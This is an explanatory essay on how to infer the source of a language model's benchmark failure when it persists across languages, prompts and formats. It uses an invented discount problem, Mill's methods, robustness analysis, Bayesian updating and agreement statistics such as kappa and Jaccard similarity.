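# Inferring where a model's failure comes from when it persists across languages, prompts and formats

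## What does it mean to ask where a model's failure comes from?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. When a model gets a question wrong, a researcher may ask it again in another language, wording or answer format. If the model still gets it wrong, the failure is persistent. The researcher may then try to infer the source of the failure, meaning the factor that would remove the failure if it were changed.

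Suppose a shop takes 20% off a $100 coat, then a further 25% off the reduced price. The first discount lowers the price to $80, and the second lowers it to the correct final price of $60. An evaluator gives a model this problem in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali, and the model answers $55 every time.

The example has to be invented because a leading model is unlikely to miss such a problem today. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected a multilingual set of school arithmetic problems and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored between 98% and 100% in each of eleven languages. But models still fail at harder tasks across languages, and researchers interpret these failures differently. In *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set aside questions that a model fails in every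 language, because they think such failures probably reflect missing knowledge. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) takes a failure at spatial reasoning in eight languages as a sign that the problem lies in the text-only modality.

"Where does the failure come from?" is hard to answer partly because it can be a question about the test, the model's computation, or how developers made the model. An answer might point to what the model learned, as with missing knowledge, or to the form in which the task was presented, as with modality.

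### Outside the model

Multilingual benchmarks often begin as English ones. To build MGSM, a widely used set of arithmetic problems, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) took 250 questions from an English benchmark and paid professional translators to put them into ten other languages. The answers stayed the same, in Arabic numerals. Some later projects start with machine translation. *MMATH* (2025) uses a language model's translation and then brings in human expertise, while *PluraMath* (2026) asks a specialist in each language to recommend the translation system. An exception is *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which also collected problems originally written in several languages for national and regional mathematics contests.

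The eight versions of the coat problem probably descend from one English test item (a benchmark question together with its reference answer, the answer that counts as right), so any flaw in that item can pass to all eight. If the English item had left out the words "the reduced price", a reader could take both discounts off the original $100, and $55 would be a reasonable answer that the evaluator marks wrong in eight languages. If the item's author had instead mistakenly stored 55 as the reference answer, a model that correctly answers $60 would be marked wrong in all eight.

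The scoring rule can also cause a failure. A short program usually extracts the answer from the model's reply, and a program that takes the last number would extract 40 from "The coat costs $60, so you save $40", even if the question asked for the price. In all these cases, the evaluator could remove the failure without changing the model. Such faults occur in practice. Peter and colleagues had to reword 22 of MGSM's 250 English questions, and that count excludes translation errors.

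### In the computation

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each token a number. Tokenizers differ even in how they treat numerals. Some split them into single digits, while GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1337 becomes 133 and 7 (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*).

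The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. The values at any point in the stack are the model's activations. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and starts again. Llama 3.2 1B, the small open model examined in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026), has 16 layers, each with 2,048 numbers per token.

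The coat error could arise while the model reads the problem. In an example from *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a model reasoned in English about a question in another language and took "two letters to each of them" to mean two letters in total. After a misreading like that, correct arithmetic still gives the wrong answer. In the coat problem, the equivalent would be activations that represent both discounts as coming off $100.

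The failure could also arise when the model produces its answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) gave several smaller open models pairs of numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A simple classifier that used only the models' activations picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, while the models were right 50–70% of the time when asked directly. After reading the numbers, the models had information about which was larger, but they often didn't use it in their answers.

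A failure that persists across languages could come from the processing between reading and answering. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) summarises recent research suggesting that early layers map every language into a common space, middle layers work within that space, and late layers turn the result into a particular language. Anthropic found features (recognisable patterns of activation) in its model Claude that are common to English, French and Chinese. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small models on five languages and measured how evenly each feature was active across them. In their 12-layer models, the most evenly shared features were in the middle layers, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. The pattern also appeared in a model trained without English. If the coat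 error arises in this kind of processing, a single defect would affect all eight languages.

Martins and Dunn dispute how far the middle layers discard information about the input's language. They took 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, averaged the activations for each sentence, and measured its distance from the average for each language. In the first, eighth and last layers, about 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. If a layer had discarded the language information, each sentence would have been equally close to all three averages.

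Both results can be right. A vector of 2,048 numbers can encode a sentence's language as well as its meaning, so the arithmetic could be common to all languages even where the language remains easy to detect. But because the language is still detectable, a defect's location in the middle layers doesn't guarantee that it affects every language.

Nor does a finding about one kind of failure carry over easily to another. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, split the work into understanding, reasoning and generating the reply. To test the first of these, they placed a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the model's reasoning. On easy mathematics problems in Swahili, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. In English it barely moved. Kang and colleagues conclude that most of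 the gap between languages comes from understanding, which seems right for gaps. They define the gap for a language, however, as the model's accuracy in its best language minus its accuracy in the language at hand:

gap(language) = best accuracy − accuracy(language)

An item that the model misses in every language lowers both scores equally. The coat problem would therefore not affect any gap between languages, so their result doesn't show whether the model misread it.

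### In the making

Developers first choose a model's architecture (the arrangement of layers and the operations inside them) and its tokenizer. They then pretrain the model, changing its internal numbers, called weights, step by step so that it predicts the next token better across a huge body of text. In post-training, they train the model further on examples of good replies, or reward it for replies that a grader accepts.

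The coat error could come from the training text, since people get this sort of problem wrong too. Chen and Rao (2007), in *When Two Plus Two Is Not Equal to Four*, found that consumers who face several percentage changes in a row tend to treat the percentages like whole numbers, which produces a systematic error. For the coat, they would add 20 and 25 to get 45% off and a price of $55. Some people have presumably written this mistake down, perhaps in many languages, and a model could have learned it from them. This is a guess about an invented case, but it shows how a mistake shoppers make could lead to a model's wrong answer in Swahili.

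A failure may also come from post-training, and experiments can separate its effects from those of pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as a preference that shifts when the same odds are given as chances of survival instead of death. They took two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. The resulting bias patterns grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction set, so pretraining mattered more for those biases. The same may not be true of other failures, such as arithmetic slips.

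### Several answers can be true

If the training text did teach the model to add successive discounts, what it learned must be stored somewhere in the weights, and it may take effect in middle layers that serve all eight languages. The error would then come from both the training text and the shared processing, because cleaner text would have prevented it and a suitable change to the middle layers would remove it now.

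Harrasse and colleagues describe a real chain of this kind. Their tokenizer often cut Arabic words into small fragments, although they had built it from equal amounts of text in all five languages. The early layers, up to the third, then had to put the words back together, which Harrasse and colleagues think partly explains the models' weaker Arabic. One person could blame the tokenizer and another the early layers without disagreeing.

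A failure can come from three separate places: the test, the model's computation, or the way the model was made. A wrong reference answer, for example, is a fault in the test and isn't part of the model at all. These places differ from David Marr's levels of analysis, which cognitive scientists use to describe a single system in terms of what problem it solves, what representations and processes it uses, and how these are physically realised. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's levels to AI.

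Several answers can be true at once, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) used a language model to grade errors on formal-language tasks. The grades suggested that the tested models understood the rules fairly well but often failed to apply them step by step, which is a finding about the models' computation. The paper also says that current architectures lack robust mechanisms for keeping track of symbols. This is a claim about how the models were made. It may be true, but models with the same architecture and different training might not make those errors, and an analysis of errors alone can't rule that out.

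Sometimes one variation is enough to show that an explanation is incomplete. Some models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, so that the model compares 11 with 9. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. In a question-and-answer format it was wrong in all of 1,000 runs, and in a plainer format it was right in all of them. (Sandoval had switched off random sampling, so the 1,000 runs amount to little more than one run repeated.) The tokenizer was the same in both formats, so it can't be sufficient to cause the error, though it may well contribute.

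### What each variation changes

An input variation changes how an evaluator presents a task but is meant to keep the task and its correct answer the same. In the coat example, the variation is language, which changes nearly all the tokens but none of the model's weights. An evaluator can also change the language of only part of the input. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, where they changed the language of one of two documents that a question depended on.

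Rewording stays within one language, and the change can be too small to see. One test by Altıntaş and colleagues replaces a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical, so the tokenizer receives a different character.

Changing the answer format can substantially change the computation a model performs. On MGSM in 2022, Google's model PaLM averaged 18.6% when it had to give the answer directly and 48.1% when it first wrote out its steps in the language of the question. When the model writes out its steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it continues from.

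Changing the modality means changing the medium, for example by showing the model a photograph of the coat's price tags instead of describing the discounts. Finally, the evaluator can give the same input to another model. This isn't strictly an input variation, but people use it for the same purpose. Models with different names may also share components. For example, Altıntaş and colleagues point out that Meta's OPT models use the tokenizer from OpenAI's GPT-2 unchanged.

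| What the evaluator changes | The test | The model's computation | The model's making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | New text, and sometimes new number conventions for the scorer; usually the same English parent and reference answer | New tokens, different work in reading and output; middle processing may be largely the same | Same weights and tokenizer; the model may draw on other parts of its training text |
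| Wording | New sentences; same reference answer and scoring rule | New tokens; same language in and out | Same |
| Answer format | Same problem and correct answer; often a new scoring rule | Different output, and more intermediate work if the model writes out steps | Same weights; some formats are commoner in training than others |
| Modality | New rendering of the item; same reference answer | Different reading stage; later layers may do much the same work | Same weights; the model may draw on image or speech data |
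| Model | Same item, reference answer and scoring rule | Potentially all of it | Whatever differs between the two models; training text, tokenizer and architecture may overlap |

"Same" in the last column means that the factor itself does not change, though its effect may. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared 54 tokenizers in models that were otherwise alike, measuring how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer made a measurable difference in every language, but the best one varied by language, and 16 of the 54 came first for at least one. The evaluator who poses the coat problem in eight languages uses the same tokenizer throughout, but it may work well for Russian and badly for Bengali.

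## What does the persistence of a failure rule out?

### Agreement and difference

This kind of inference predates language models. John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) describes several methods for finding the cause of an effect. In the method of agreement, an investigator gathers cases in which the effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they all share. In the method of difference, the investigator compares a case in which the effect occurs with one in which it doesn't, chosen so that the two differ in only one other circumstance. That circumstance is the cause, or a necessary part of it.

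An evaluator who sees a model answer $55 in eight languages and concludes that something deep in the model is at fault is using the method of agreement. The failure persisted when the language changed, so the evaluator infers that the cause must be something the eight cases have in common. But the method singles out a cause only when the cases share a single circumstance, and these share the English original, the reference answer, the scoring program, the tokenizer and the weights. For the coat problem, the method can at best produce a list of possible causes.

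Sandoval's question about 9.8 and 9.11 comes closer to the method of difference, because a small model always got it wrong in one format and always got it right in another. Whatever differs between those two formats is at least part of the cause.

Mill also saw a deeper problem with the method of agreement, which is that the same effect can have different causes in different cases. He called this plurality of causes. If circumstances A, B and C come before an effect in one case, and A, D and E come before it in another, C may have produced the effect in the first case and E in the second. A may have had no effect, even though it is the only circumstance the cases share. Similarly, if two extremely selfish people have one thing in common in their upbringing, that thing didn't necessarily make them selfish, since people can become selfish in many ways. In the coat problem, the model might misread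 the German word for "further", mishandle numerals in Bengali, and have a different weakness in each of the other six languages.

More cases help with this, because if A isn't the cause, the effect must have, in Mill's words, "as many different causes as there are instances", which gets harder to believe as cases accumulate. Mill thought the mere number of cases matters only for this reason. (Repetition also helps to establish the facts at the start, and it's useful with language models because their answers can vary from run to run.) Once separate causes are no longer credible, further cases of the same kind add nothing. One case that removes a circumstance all the others shared is worth more than any number of further cases like them. By this standard, a ninth translation of the coat problem adds very little, and a new discount problem written by someone who has never seen the original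 would be much more useful, even in English.

Separate causes can also share an earlier source. Mill gave the example of heat, which friction, percussion and chemical action each produce. Scientists had come to think that the ultimate source was the same in all three cases. Eight different misreadings in eight languages could likewise all result from training text with too few discount problems.

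### Ruling out rivals

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) bases its account of such inferences on eliminating rival explanations. In its main example, from physics, the botanist Robert Brown noticed in 1827 that pollen grains from one plant kept moving in water. He first suspected their unusual size and shape, but pollen from other plants moved too. The motion might also have come from a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, but Brown found that particles of powdered minerals moved as well. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. In 1905 Einstein explained it by the agitation of the liquid's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin later cited these experiments as evidence for that explanation.

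According to Schupbach, these experiments supported the molecular explanation because each produced a result that a rival explanation still under consideration had predicted would not occur. For example, powdered stone moved, but it should have stayed still if a vital force moved the grains.

Call the favoured hypothesis H, the rival H′, the earlier results E and the new result R. Schupbach requires that H and H′ both explain E, that they compete, that H strongly explains R while H′ strongly explains the absence of R, and that R then occurs. To make "strongly explains" exact, Schupbach uses a measure of how well a hypothesis h explains a result e, where Pr(h | e) is the probability of h given e:

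explanatory power = [Pr(h | e) − Pr(h | not e)] ÷ [Pr(h | e) + Pr(h | not e)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a strong explanation scores close to 1. These conditions imply that R is nearly certain if H is true and nearly impossible if H′ is true. Observing R therefore effectively rules out H′ and makes H more probable. The increase depends on how plausible H′ was initially and how well it fitted the earlier results.

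Tests don't have to look different to count as diverse. Brown's experiments with two kinds of pollen were almost identical, but the second ruled out the idea that the shape of the first pollen mattered. Conversely, versions of a test in eight languages look very different, but to someone who suspects a flaw in the English original, they amount to the same test eight times. An evaluator needs a discriminating variation, which is a change to the input under which two rival explanations predict different results. Whether a variation discriminates depends on which explanations are being compared. Changing the language can discriminate between a weakness in German and a defect that affects all languages, but not between two explanations that both predict failure in every language, so a spatial-reasoning test in eight written languages can't show that text as a medium is to blame.

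Brownian motion also varied with the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid, and Schupbach counts these facts as part of the analysis. Someone who knows that a failure persists, but not what makes it better or worse, has less evidence than Perrin had.

### The coat problem in numbers

Bayes' theorem shows how much eight failures can establish. Consider three explanations of the $55 answers:

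- The model has a shared defect, such as a habit of adding successive percentages, which affects every language.
- The model has separate weaknesses in the separate languages.
- The item is faulty. The English original omits "the reduced price", and so do all its translations.

Suppose that before any test the evaluator gives these explanations probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and for now treats them as the only possibilities and as mutually exclusive. If there is a shared defect, the chance that the model fails in all eight languages is 0.9, and otherwise it fails in none. The same goes for a faulty item. If there are only separate weaknesses, the model has a 0.3 chance of failing in each language, independently of the others, so the chance of eight failures is 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007. (This ignores the fact that the wrong answer was $55 every time, which would count even more heavily against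 separate weaknesses.)

To update, the evaluator multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result:

shared defect: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

separate weaknesses: 0.5 × 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.00003

faulty item: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Dividing each product by their sum, about 0.45, gives the new probabilities.

| | Shared defect | Separate weaknesses | Faulty item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
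| After a failure in one language | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| After failures in two languages | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| After failures in eight languages | 0.60 | 0.00007 | 0.40 |

Separate weaknesses started as the most probable explanation but now have almost no probability, and most of that drop came in the first two languages. But the odds of a shared defect against a faulty item started at 0.3 to 0.2, or 1.5, and have not changed. Even eighty languages would not change them, because the chance of failure in each language is the same under both explanations.

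In line with Schupbach's result, the seven failures after the first confirmed a shared defect, raising its probability from 0.45 to 0.60. But they also raised the probability of a faulty item by the same proportion, from 0.30 to 0.40, so this confirmation did not favor one explanation over the other. When a rival explanation drops out, its probability goes to all those that remain, including any that nobody has thought of.

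A new problem in English can separate a shared defect in the model from a fault in the original item, which testing seven more languages couldn't do. The two explanations predict different results on the new problem. Suppose a second author writes one with two successive discounts and checks the wording carefully. If the model has the defect, it will probably fail again, say with a chance of 0.9. If the old item was at fault, the chance of failure is perhaps 0.1. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of a shared defect by nine, from 1.5 to 13.5, and raises its probability to 93%. A correct answer divides the odds by nine and lowers the probability to 14%.

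The starting probabilities here are invented, but they matter more than the number of languages, and for strong models they may well favour a flawed question over a lack of ability. In Peter and colleagues' work, three leading models of 2025 missed at most 2% of the corrected questions in any language, whereas about 9% of the English originals had needed rewording. If even half of those flaws led to a wrong mark, flawed questions would cause more than twice as many failures as questions the models couldn't do. A failure in all eight languages would leave that ratio roughly unchanged.

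### Why eight failures may count as two

The calculation treated weaknesses in different languages as independent, which overstates the evidence against language weaknesses as the cause. A model that is weak in Swahili is probably weak in Bengali too, if only because its training text contained little of either. Suppose that correlated weaknesses raise the chance of eight failures from 0.3⁸ to 0.1. The products are then 0.27, 0.05 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 0.54 for a shared defect, 0.10 for language weaknesses and 0.36 for a faulty item. These are almost the same as the figures for two independent failures, because 0.3² is 0.09. The eight correlated failures are therefore slightly weaker evidence against language weaknesses than two independent failures would be. Researchers can measure how strongly failures in different languages are correlated, so an evaluator needn't guess.

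Older accounts of this kind of reasoning assume independence. In Schupbach's presentation of his argument, the philosopher William Wimsatt considered n ways of detecting something, each of which misleads with probability p. If they mislead independently, the chance that all of them mislead at once is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The figure 0.3⁸ is an example. Schupbach accepts the arithmetic but denies that it describes good scientific practice. Brown's experiments with pollen and with minerals could both have misled for the same reason, such as something peculiar to water, so learning that one was misleading would cast doubt on the other. They were still the right experiments to compare for testing whether the motion needed living matter.

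Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, defend a more careful version of the idea. They distinguish two things that people mean by independent evidence. Evidence is ontically independent if it comes from different materials, instruments or theories. It is conditionally independent if, once the truth or falsity of the hypothesis H is settled, one result has no bearing on the probability of the other:

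Pr(E₁ and E₂ | H) = Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H)

and likewise for "not H". If each result also supports H by itself, their likelihood ratios multiply. (A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false.) Two results with ratios of 3 and 4 have a joint ratio of 12, so together they support H more strongly than either does alone.

In the coat problem, multiplying without checking these conditions overstates the support for a shared defect. A single failure is 1.9 times as probable if there is a shared defect as if there isn't. Multiplying eight such ratios gives about 176, which would raise the probability of a shared defect from 30% to almost 99%. The correct ratio for all eight failures together is 3.5, which raises it to 60%. Most of the discrepancy comes from the faulty item. If there is no shared defect, a failure in English makes a faulty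 item more probable, which makes a failure in German more probable, so the failures aren't conditionally independent. Schupbach made the same objection in general terms, and Stegenga and Menon find it compelling. They maintain only that conditional independence is sufficient for some gain in support, and they admit that researchers can rarely tell whether they have it.

Shared steps are also easy to overlook. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using both electron and light microscopes observed a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artifact. The observations had relied on the same technique for preparing samples, which Stegenga and Menon describe as a bottleneck. When an English original is translated into eight languages, the original is the same kind of bottleneck.

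A conclusion can still be true when all the evidence for it depends on one source. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that genetic material is DNA, including chemical analysis, enzyme tests and molecular weight. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purified extract, which might have contained traces of protein that were the actual genetic material. This was a fair objection, even though the conclusion was right. Likewise, an evaluator who infers a shared defect from a model's failures on eight translations of an unchecked item may be correct without having shown it.

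Ontic independence isn't enough either, as Stegenga and Menon show with an invented murder. Half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% for the others. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to one third. Something similar could happen with a language model that wrongly gave a price as $55 in English and $70 in German. Either mistake alone might suggest a shared defect, but together they would count against one, since a single defect ought to produce the same wrong price in both languages.

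### When the answers are bound to agree

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but rejects it for many comparisons of scientific simulations. Climate scientists, for example, may run two simulations that represent clouds in incompatible ways, find that both predict substantial warming, and take the agreement as evidence about the real climate. On Schupbach's account, they would need an explanation of the agreement (both simulations are reliable on this point, and the warming is real) and a rival that predicts disagreement. Harris argues that they can't have both. If they think at most one treatment of clouds can be reliable, they must give the explanation a probability of zero. If they think the difference between the treatments doesn't matter, no rival predicts that the second simulation will disagree.

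This objection doesn't apply to tests of language models. The evaluator wants to know about the model itself and isn't using it to simulate something else, so the tests are experiments like Brown's. But Harris illustrates the argument with two imaginary rooms of witnesses, and both have counterparts in multilingual testing.

A persistent failure can rule out an explanation even when the individual failures don't share a cause. Suppose a sound English problem has eight translations, and one of them is faithful, but the evaluator doesn't know which. If the model fails all eight, it has failed the faithful one, so bad translation can't explain every failure. The evaluator can conclude this without explaining the other seven. Similarly, if an investigator knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, and everyone there independently names the same suspect, the investigator should become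 more confident that the suspect is guilty, because the witness, whoever it is, has named that suspect. The translation argument depends on the English problem being sound, because a faithful translation of a flawed question is also flawed.

An evaluator learns less from testing additional languages when a model handles them through common processing. If the processing were entirely shared, the evaluator could predict every other result from the first. Suppose an evaluator is already sure that the model has no separate language weaknesses, and assigns a probability of 0.6 to a shared defect and 0.4 to a faulty test item. Failures in eight languages leave these probabilities unchanged, because both explanations predict failure in every language. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use persistence as evidence of a defect in a model's common core, because the more firmly they already believe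 in that core, the less additional languages can add.

Agreement can also be uninformative because one of the tests is poor. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, imagines two particle detectors of different design that signal at the same moment. If the second is so noisy that it has a 50% chance of signalling when there is no particle, its agreement is no evidence that the first is reliable. A language in which a model fails most tasks is a similarly noisy detector. Qwen3-4B's Swahili is weak, so it would probably fail the coat problem in Swahili whatever the reason for its failure in English.

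Staley also describes two good detectors that work on different principles but sit behind the same shield. If unexpected radiation gets through, it sets off both, so one false assumption about the shielding can make both wrong. Staley separates the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. That claim is less secure the more easily a failed background assumption would overturn it. Eight failures can look like strong evidence of a shared defect, but the claim that they are evidence of one is insecure if it depends on a single unchecked English question.

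Staley's remedy is discriminant validation, which he takes from psychologists' work on measurement. It means checking that the different tests don't also agree when the thing they should detect is absent. A physicist would keep the particles away from the detectors and see whether both still signalled. An evaluator could give the eight versions of the coat problem to fluent speakers who understand successive discounts. If they also answer $55, the failure doesn't depend on any defect in the model.

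### A statistical method that needs the outcome to vary

Statisticians have developed a formal way to find causes by looking for what stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with data from several environments, which might be different experiments or different places. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives ten countries as an example, and eight languages would do as well. In each environment e, researchers record an outcome Yᵉ and some variables X₁ᵉ to Xₚᵉ that might cause it. The method assumes that there is a set S* of these variables for which

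the distribution of Yᵉ given the variables in S* is the same for every e

The direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as the environments don't act on Y itself or change how its causes produce it. If the scoring program misread Bengali numerals, for example, the language would directly affect the recorded outcome, which would break this condition. Peters and colleagues also deal mainly with cases where no hidden variable influences the outcome.

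Usually several sets of variables pass the test of invariance, and nobody knows which of them is S*. The method therefore goes through every possible subset S, including the empty set, and tests whether the distribution of Y given S is the same in all environments. It then keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passed:

Ŝ = the intersection of all subsets S that pass

If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance with probability at most α, say 5%, then

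Pr(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

S* itself passes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection contains nothing outside S*. So the probability that the method wrongly identifies a cause is at most α.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model many discount problems in English and Bengali and can tell from its activations when it has misread one. In both languages, the model fails 90% of the problems it misreads and 10% of the others. It misreads one problem in eight in English and five in eight in Bengali, so it fails 20% of the English problems and 60% of the Bengali ones. The failure rates differ when no variables are taken into account, so the empty set doesn't pass. They are equal once the evaluator takes misreading into account, so the set that contains misreading passes, and the method reports misreading as a cause.

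If everything else stays the same but the model instead misreads half the problems in each language, it fails 50% in each. Misreading is as damaging as before, but the empty set now passes too, because the failure rate is the same in both languages without accounting for any factor. This makes the intersection of the passing sets empty, so the method reports no cause.

The coat problem is the extreme case because the outcome is the same in all eight languages. The empty set therefore passes, and the method identifies no cause. Adding a ninth language with the same outcome wouldn't change this. The result doesn't rule out a cause, including one in the model, because the method can't detect causes when the outcome never varies across environments. Bühlmann points out that the guarantee against identifying false causes doesn't extend to power, the chance of finding the real ones. Power depends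 on how much the environments differ in relevant ways, and it can be zero.

The method needs data in which the outcome changes between conditions, as in a real example from Peters and colleagues. In gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had left the cells alone, which was enough to reject the empty set. After taking a second gene's activity into account, they found no significant difference between the two conditions, so the second gene became a plausible cause.

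### When more than one cause is enough

The Bayesian example treated the shared defect and the faulty item as alternatives, but both may be present. Suppose the coat question omits "the reduced price" and the model also adds successive percentages whatever the wording. Either fault alone is enough to produce $55. When several causes are each enough to produce a failure, the failure is overdetermined, which affects what an evaluator can learn from changing one thing at a time.

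| What is wrong | Answer now | After rewording the item | After repairing the model | After doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | $55 | $55 | $60 | $60 |
| Only the item | $55 | $60 | $55 | $60 |
| Both | $55 | $55 | $55 | $60 |

If an evaluator rewords the item and still gets $55, the wording wasn't the sole cause of the failure, but it may have been a cause. As the table shows, the answer stays at $55 both when only the model is at fault and when the model and the wording both are. The same holds for any factor that an evaluator varies. If a failure persists when the language changes from English to German, it doesn't require English, but something about English may still have been enough to cause it in English.

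In overdetermination, two sufficient causes operate in the same case, whereas in Mill's plurality of causes, different causes operate in different cases. Mill was right that plurality doesn't weaken the method of difference. If the effect disappears when an investigator removes A, then A was at least a necessary part of the cause on that occasion. But if the effect remains, A may still have been enough to produce it, because another cause could have been enough too.

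This is also a problem for the idea that a failure has a single source. In the bottom row of the table, changing either fault alone leaves the answer at $55, so only the two faults together qualify as the source.

Schupbach also counts some compatible explanations as competitors. Molecular motion and a vital force could in principle both have moved Brown's pollen, but on Schupbach's account they compete because anyone who accepts one has no further reason, from the motion itself, to believe in the other. Treating them as competitors is reasonable in physics, where vital forces had little else in their favour. Faults in benchmark questions are common, though, and a defect in the model doesn't make them rarer. If about 9% of a benchmark's questions have flawed wording, an evaluator who has established that the model adds percentages should still allow roughly a 9% chance that the coat question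 is flawed too, unless someone has checked it.

An evaluator has to change the suspected factors together as well as separately to detect overdetermination. This quickly becomes laborious, since five factors make ten pairs, and some failures may need three or more changes at once. Checking the test item first is usually less work, because a careful reader can tell whether a question omits a phrase without running the model.

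## When do failures in two languages or formats count as the same failure?

The coat problem is a single question with a single wrong answer, so it is easy to tell that the failure recurs. Evaluators usually work with hundreds of questions, and when they say that a model fails "in the same way" in English and Bengali, they can mean four things. The model may have the same average accuracy in both languages, fail the same items (item-level agreement), give the same wrong answers to those items (same-answer agreement), or make the same mistake in its reasoning. Each claim in this list supports a common cause better than the one before it, but is harder to establish.

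### Equal scores can hide different failures

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 items wrong in English and 30 wrong in Bengali. It scores 70% in both languages whether the two sets of errors are identical or have nothing in common. If they have nothing in common, the model fails 60 different items, each in only one language, so no failure persists across the two.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) contains a milder case. Eight models answered the same yes-or-no political questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. DeepSeek's share of yes answers stayed between 54% and 60%, and significance tests found no effect of language, but the model gave the same answer in all four languages on only 81% of the questions. (These questions have no correct answers, but the arithmetic would be the same for errors.)

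McNemar's test uses only the items whose result changes between two conditions, and checks whether more of them change in one direction than in the other. If a model fails 30 items in English and a different 30 in Bengali, the changes cancel, and the test finds no difference between the two languages even though they have no failures in common.

A result can also fall short of significance because the test was too small, so an evaluator who wants to claim that two scores are equal needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, say five percentage points, and claims equivalence only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in each language on the same 100 items, and 18 of those items are wrong in both. The observed difference is zero, but the interval runs from about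 −8 to +8 points, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence. With the same proportions, that would take about 260 items, and the claim would still cover only the average scores. To claim that individual results rarely change, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the share of items that change. If none of 100 items changed, the true share could still be as high as 3%.

### Counting shared errors

The simplest measure of item-level agreement is error overlap, the number of shared errors divided by the number of errors in one language (the smaller number, if they differ). Jaccard similarity divides by a larger group:

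Jaccard similarity = items failed in both languages ÷ items failed in at least one

Neither is zero when errors coincide only by chance. If the two languages fail independently, the expected number of shared errors is 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9, so a third of the errors or so will overlap for no reason. Cohen's kappa subtracts the chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

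Agreement here includes items the model gets right in both languages. If results in the two languages were independent, agreement would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is 0 at that level and 1 when the results always match.

| Shared errors, out of 30 in each language | Error overlap | Jaccard, on errors | Jaccard, on correct answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.43 |
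| 9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All these measures take the marks for granted, although Peter and colleagues traced many wrong marks to mistranslated questions and misread answers.

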